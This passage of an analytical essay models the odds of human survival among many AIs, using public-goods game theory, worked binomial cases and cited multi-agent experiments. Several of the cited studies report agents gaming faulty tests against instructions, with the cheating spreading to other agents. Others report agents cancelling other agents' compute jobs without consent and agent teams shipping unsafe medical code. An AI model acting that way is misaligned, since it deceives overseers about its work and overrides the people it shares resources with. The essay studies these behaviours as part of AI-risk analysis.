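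In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. The average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 but rose from about 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6-sol. These numbers might be enough if humans needed only one volunteer, but the falling shares would be alarming for both models if humans needed a fixed proportion of all AIs to help.

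Sharing information didn't guarantee action either. In another setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic calendar. Some patients' information arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 failed to book one of those patients in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Messages between agents even seemed to make results worse, since Opus 5 did better when agents shared only patient notes and the calendar. Explicit instructions, including to book urgent patients the same day and to act on news from other callers, raised its success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%.

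In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined whether responsibility gets lost when agents divide up a job. They asked either one Claude agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

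Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases on average than programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. More capable models were therefore not consistently better or worse at working safely in teams.

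In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Across the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the safety difference between single agents and teams. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the difference in only one model.

The remedies worked much as the theory of the volunteer's dilemma predicts. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety didn't reliably close the gap in the sepsis task. Naming one of them as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written statement of what the system had to achieve. Paliskara and colleagues also found that having a team lead improved the results of Claude teams of every size in the budget task.

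Caring AIs should therefore do better if they name a guardian than if each only knows that humans need protection. But these leads worked with agents that cooperated and accepted their authority. A guardian among rival AIs would first have to obtain that authority. The agents in the sepsis task also had no sacrifice of their own to avoid. They often ignored problems because the problems lay outside an assigned task, which is different from hoping that another agent will make the sacrifice.

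### Does better reasoning reduce giving?

Early results suggested that models that reason at length before answering would be worse at providing public goods. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 in groups of seven over 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally, so the group earned the most when everyone contributed everything, though each agent could earn more by giving nothing. Agents could also join an institution whose members could reward or punish one another.

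The ordinary models gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models gave between 5.4 and 12.6. This looks like the free-riding that theory predicts from players who work out their own interests. But the two groups also differed in size and training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

Newer results don't consistently show that reasoning makes outcomes worse for the group. Across six games, Kumar and colleagues found that reasoning versions of models played no further from the group's best outcome than ordinary versions. A tenfold increase in model size moved play closer to that outcome by about 5% of the distance between it and the selfish equilibrium. Prompting models to think about what the other players believed also helped slightly. But *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can make the group's results worse when resources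 are scarce.

A model may also reason correctly without acting on its conclusion. Huynh and colleagues asked their models separately whether contributing an equal share or nothing would earn more on average. Three of the five mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed. Equilibrium theory assumes that players act on such calculations. It may therefore describe these models poorly but later AIs well, if those AIs pursue their goals more consistently.

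### Players with nothing at stake

The closest these games come to an indifferent player is the version of Milinski's game with zero risk. Nobody can lose anything by missing the target, so contributing reduces a player's own payoff and helps no one. Four of the five models contributed anyway. Huynh and colleagues then removed the moral language from the instructions, and in another version they also told each player that only its own final cash mattered. The average contributions out of 40 were:

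| Model | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, own cash is all that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The first column is mildly encouraging because it suggests that an AI could contribute out of habit, without caring about the result. Such a habit could keep an uncaring AI from damaging what humans need. But three of the four models with this habit lost most of it after a single statement of a selfish goal. An uncaring AI with strong goals of its own would probably behave more as the models did in the second column than in the first.

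None of the public-goods games included an attacker, but something similar appeared among agents that shared a computing budget. Any agent could cancel or shrink another's jobs. Paliskara and colleagues found that GPT and Qwen agents did so without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. The agents took resources for their own users' jobs, not to harm anyone, much as an uncaring AI might take farmland. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, but that total included the work of the agents that took over the budget, and humans displaced by an AI's factories would have no share in what the factories made.

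The experiments also offer a small test of whether competition removes a willingness to contribute. Within a group, the player who gives less ends up with more, whether or not the group reaches its target, unless everyone is certain to lose everything. Huynh and colleagues used their results to simulate populations in which agents tend to copy whoever earns more. In a population of six, Qwen, which gave the least compared with its groupmates, became the most common model. At a 90% risk, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random.

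In a population of 30 that formed many random groups, Gemini became the most common model at moderate and high risks. A model can do well in such a population because its groups succeed more often than other groups. For human survival, all the AIs share a single group because there is only one Earth to keep habitable. The population of six, where the low contributor won, is therefore the closer match.

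## Calculating the odds of survival in four worked cases

Suppose again that ten equally strong AIs share the world, and that each has a 30% chance of caring whether humans live, so on average three of them care. The four cases below are illustrations, not forecasts, and differ only in how the AIs' contributions combine. In each case, every caring AI contributes, and survival means that some humans live somewhere.

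In Case A, each AI rules its own territory, and nobody can attack or pollute across a border. A caring AI keeps the people in its territory alive. One caring AI is enough, so survival is a best-shot good.

In Case B, humans depend on a shared Earth that the caring AIs must protect together. Each AI has one unit of force, but a caring AI can spare only 0.4 units to protect humans. If the uncaring AIs encroach one at a time, and protection must exceed an encroacher's force, as in the combined rule, then survival is a threshold good that takes at least three caring AIs. Two supply only 0.8 units, and three supply 1.2.

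In Case C, no one can stop anyone else, and each uncaring AI does one unit of harm to the shared Earth. Humans can survive four units but not five, so at least six of the ten AIs must care. The waste-heat example had a similar limit, where a fifth AI took the warming past 6 K.

In Case D, every AI has a weapon that nobody can block, and any uncaring AI will use it or set it off by accident. Survival is therefore a weakest-link good, which means humans survive only if all ten AIs care.

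### The binomial sums

If the AIs' motives are independent, the probability that exactly k of the ten care is

P(k) = [10! / (k! (10 − k)!)] × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10−k)

The part in square brackets counts the ways of choosing which k AIs care. The formula gives:

| Number of caring AIs | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.121 |
| 2 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.103 |
| 6 | 0.037 |
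| 7 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.0014 |
| 9 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.000006 |

The odds of survival in each case are a sum over part of this table:

| Case | Caring AIs needed | Sum | Odds of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: separate territories | At least 1 | 1 − 0.028 | 0.97 |
| B: joint enforcement | At least 3 | 1 − (0.028 + 0.121 + 0.233) | 0.62 |
| C: shared Earth, harms add up | At least 6 | 0.037 + 0.009 + 0.0014 + 0.0001 + 0.000006 | 0.05 |
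| D: unblockable weapon | All 10 | 0.3¹⁰ | 0.000006 |

Humans are about 165,000 times as likely to survive in Case A as in Case D, although the AIs are equally likely to care in both. For humans to have even odds of surviving, each AI's chance of caring must be about 7% in Case A, 26% in Case B, 55% in Case C and 93% in Case D. If one person puts that chance at 10% and another at 50%, both would expect humans to survive in Case A and die in Case D, and their disagreement would matter most in Case B.

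The odds also depend on the assumption that every caring AI contributes. If each one had only a 50% chance of acting, perhaps because it hoped that another would, the odds would fall from 0.97 to 0.80 in Case A and from 0.62 to 0.18 in Case B.

### What happens if the AIs share their motives

The simplest kind of correlation is all or nothing. Suppose that with probability s all ten AIs have the same motives, so that either all of them care or none do, and that otherwise their motives are independent. If P is the odds of survival with independent motives, the new odds are

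s × 0.3 + (1 − s) × P

| Case | Independent motives (s = 0) | Shared half the time (s = 0.5) | Always shared (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.000006 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

Correlation between the AIs' motives lowers the odds of survival when humans need only a few caring AIs and raises them when humans need many. If the AIs always share their motives, the rule for combining contributions makes no difference, because the ten then count as one. In Case D, survival is so unlikely with independent motives that even a 1% chance of shared motives multiplies the odds by about 500, to 0.003.

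People who estimate whether AIs will care often assume, without saying so, that the AIs share motives. For example, Greenblatt's 35% chance that AIs would care enough was for AIs in general, which is closer to the last column of the table than to ten separate draws.

There are good reasons to expect some correlation. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so many of the AIs in use are likely to be copies. Companies that train their own models tend to imitate methods that have worked, and AIs that help build their successors may pass on their own flaws. But developers adapt models to different tasks with different data, which could make the models' motives less alike.

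### How alike today's models are

Most of the evidence is about errors, which are easier to measure than motives. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

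The same researchers simulated a job market that resembles Case A because an applicant needed only one firm to say yes. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random, about 20% received none.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, express this loss as an effective number of independent forecasters. For N AIs whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

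N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The errors of ten copies of one small model had a correlation of 0.70, making the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Across four families of small models, the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten AIs equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. At that correlation, even a million AIs would be equivalent to no more than 2.5. If motives were as correlated as these errors, in the all-or-nothing way described above, the odds of survival in the four cases would be 0.70, 0.49, 0.15 and 0.12.

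Begin and colleagues trace much of the likeness to preference optimisation, a training step that makes a model favour answers people prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Developers use the same kind of training to make models behave well, so it might also make their motives more alike, whether those motives are good or bad. The experiments covered only two-answer questions, many about common misconceptions.

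Larger models also err together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Choosing models that differ more helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. Pairs with the least similar writing patterns still agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

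How much of this similarity is real depends on the baseline. Two models may fail together simply because a question is hard. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for the difficulty of each question in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But if all the models in a test are alike, any question they all fail will look hard, so the adjustment can also hide real similarity.

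*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to the claim that models give nearly interchangeable answers to creative prompts. It found that 20–32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt passed the original study's similarity threshold. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

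If making an AI care is so difficult that ten developers fail separately, humans are no more likely to survive than if all ten had copied the same mistake. The distinction matters for prevention, since a wider variety of developers would help only if the failures came from copying. Different methods may not be enough either, because they may share ways of failing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this possibility in an analysis that it describes as exploratory.

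### Evidence about values

Studies of values address motives more directly, but their results conflict. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) tested ten American and Chinese models on 3,000 dilemmas based on Reddit posts. The models chose among actions that expressed different values, such as security or benevolence. Their overall priorities were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every two models. Among 47 people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

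This probably exaggerates the contrast. Each model's priorities are an average over thousands of choices, while each person made only about a hundred, so chance alone would make people look more varied. Models with the same average priorities can also disagree about particular dilemmas. The values that models expressed in a questionnaire correlated at only about 0.3 with the values in their choices, so neither measure reliably predicts what an AI would do with real power.

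*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also finds convergence among leading models. Most were closest to the same type of human values, which fits only 10.5% of World Values Survey respondents.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports much more disagreement. Its more than 300,000 requests forced twelve models to favour one worthy value over another. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of these requests. That threshold is easy to meet because twelve models form 66 pairs, but more than 70,000 requests divided most of the models. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. *Value Leakage* (2026) also reports large differences in how models' own values bias the information they give.

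AI models seem to be most alike when they come from the same developer. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models pick up the values behind people's choices or only superficial preferences. All the models strongly tended to pick up the superficial preferences instead of the values, but models from the same developer gave more similar answers.

This suggests a more realistic calculation. Suppose that the ten AIs come from three developers, which built four, three and three of them. All of a developer's AIs share the same motives, but the developers' results are independent:

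| Case | Developers that must succeed | Odds of survival |
|---|---|---|
| A | At least one | 0.66 |
| B | At least one | 0.66 |
| C | At least two | 0.22 |
| D | All three | 0.03 |

The odds in Case B are slightly better than with ten independent AIs, because any developer that succeeds supplies at least three caring AIs. Humans would gain nothing from a developer's fourth AI in any of the cases.

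We can't tell from present models which of these calculations is closest to the truth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports little evidence so far of correlated failures in deployed systems of several AIs, though the risk may grow as such systems become more common. But the measured correlations are high enough that full independence is a poor default assumption.

### When AIs copy one another

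AIs that start out different can also become more alike through contact. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricking the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among those who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work.

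An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Within three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

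Copying would hardly matter in Case D, because the first violation is already fatal, but it could be decisive in Case C. There, six caring AIs out of ten are just enough for humans to survive. If each of the six has a 10% chance of copying the encroachers, perhaps because it sees them go unpunished, the chance that none of them does so is only 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

These experiments are weak evidence that motives themselves spread, because a teammate's cheat gave agents a working method as well as a bad example, and most of the experiments used copies of one model. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But none of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

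Some models may also resist copying cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so resistance may depend on the setting.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had passed, but 82% did if it showed that the cheat had passed. Caring AIs might therefore do better to object to the first factory on protected land, before building there looks normal.

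### Counting power instead of heads

In all four cases, every AI has the same strength. Case B changes completely if one AI is much stronger than the rest. Suppose one AI holds 30% of all force and the other nine hold about 7.8% each. As before, a caring AI can spare 40% of its force to protect humans.

If the strongest AI cares, it can spare 12% of all force, which is more than any other AI has. If it doesn't care, the other nine can spare at most 28% between them, which is less than the 30% it has. Humans therefore survive exactly when the strongest AI cares, regardless of how many of the other nine do. The odds of survival equal its chance of caring, and they fall from 0.62 to 0.30.

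Computing power gives a rough idea of how unequal AIs might be. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had over a million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI's share was only about 10–15% of the world's working AI chips. But the article also shows that if the two leading developers had 20% between them and grew a third faster each year than the world as a whole, they would have about 80% within five years.

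Suppose each of those two developers ran one AI with 40% of all force. If either AI were uncaring, the other nine could spare at most 24%, too little to stop it. Humans would survive only if both cared, so the odds in Case B would fall to 0.3², or 0.09. Survival would change from a threshold good to a weakest-link good between the two AIs.

Chips are an imperfect measure of force, partly because the company that uses them may not own them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. An AI that runs on someone else's chips may be weaker than its share of computing power suggests, because the owner could cut it off.

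The right weights also depend on the case. In Case A, survival depends on how many AIs hold enough land and supplies to keep people alive. If only two do, the odds fall from 0.97 to 0.51. In Case D, survival depends on how many can make the weapon. If only two can, the odds rise from 0.000006 to 0.09, however strong or weak the other eight are.

### What time does to the odds

The odds so far come from a single draw of motives, with no later accidents. Suppose that humans get through the draw but then face a 0.1% risk of extinction every year. Their chance of surviving 1,000 years is

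0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Over the 300 years in Greenblatt's definition of extinction, the chance of survival is 74%. A constant risk of any size makes extinction almost certain eventually, but a falling risk may not. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, humans would have about an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. Long-term safety therefore depends more on whether the risk keeps falling than on its size at the start.

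Motives may not stay fixed either. Competition could select against care, and even without competition, each generation of AIs might differ from the last. If ten new AIs with independently drawn motives replaced the old ones ten times in a row, humans' chance of surviving all ten replacements would be about 0.75 in Case A and 0.008 in Case B. AIs that reliably passed on their values would avoid these repeated draws, but this would help humans only if the original values were good enough.

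A case can also change its class. Suppose Case A holds today, but each year there is a 1% chance that someone invents a weapon that can cross any border. After 50 years, the chance that the borders still hold is 0.61. If the new weapon turns Case A into Case D, the odds of survival fall from 0.97 to 0.59, although no AI's motives have changed.

Case C can turn into Case D through growth alone. At first, humans can survive four uncaring AIs that do one unit of harm each. If each AI's harm doubles, humans can survive only two:

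| Doublings of harm | Uncaring AIs that humans can survive | Odds of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.00014 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.000006 |

If industry doubled every year, this would take three years. Change can also improve the odds. If caring AIs became able to enforce a limit on harm, Case C could become Case B. A sealed refuge that the weapon couldn't reach could turn Case D into something like Case A.

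### Common mistakes

An argument can go wrong by changing the meaning of "survival" midway, even if each step looks correct. In Case A, the chance that some humans survive somewhere is 0.97. But if each AI rules a tenth of the world's people and nobody can move, most people survive only if at least six AIs care, and the chance of that is 0.05. An argument makes this mistake when it starts with one safe territory and concludes that "humanity" or "people" will survive.

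Mistaking indifference for free-riding leads to the wrong remedy. Anyone who proposes more trust or better communication as the whole solution to Case C has probably made this mistake, because the AIs doing the harm there are indifferent to human survival.

Extreme odds often suggest that someone has assumed independence. They come from multiplying the same probability many times, as in the 0.000006 of Case D or the near certainty that at least one of 1,000 AIs will care. The error can make human survival look too likely or too unlikely, so even a cautious-sounding conclusion may contain it.

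Suppose the only caring AI among ten split into 91 copies that shared its machines. Then 91 of 100 AIs would care, but together they would have no more power than the original. If a calculation gave humans better odds after the split, it would be counting AIs instead of measuring their power. Any argument that relies on "most AIs" without saying what those AIs control is likely to make the same mistake.

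A probability of survival is incomplete without a time period. A 97% chance of surviving the next 1,000 years is a much stronger claim than a 97% chance of surviving the next decade. If the yearly risk is constant, it can be about 0.3% for the decade but only about 0.003% for the 1,000 years. The longer claim also requires the borders, the balance of power and the AIs' motives to stay good enough for all 1,000 years.
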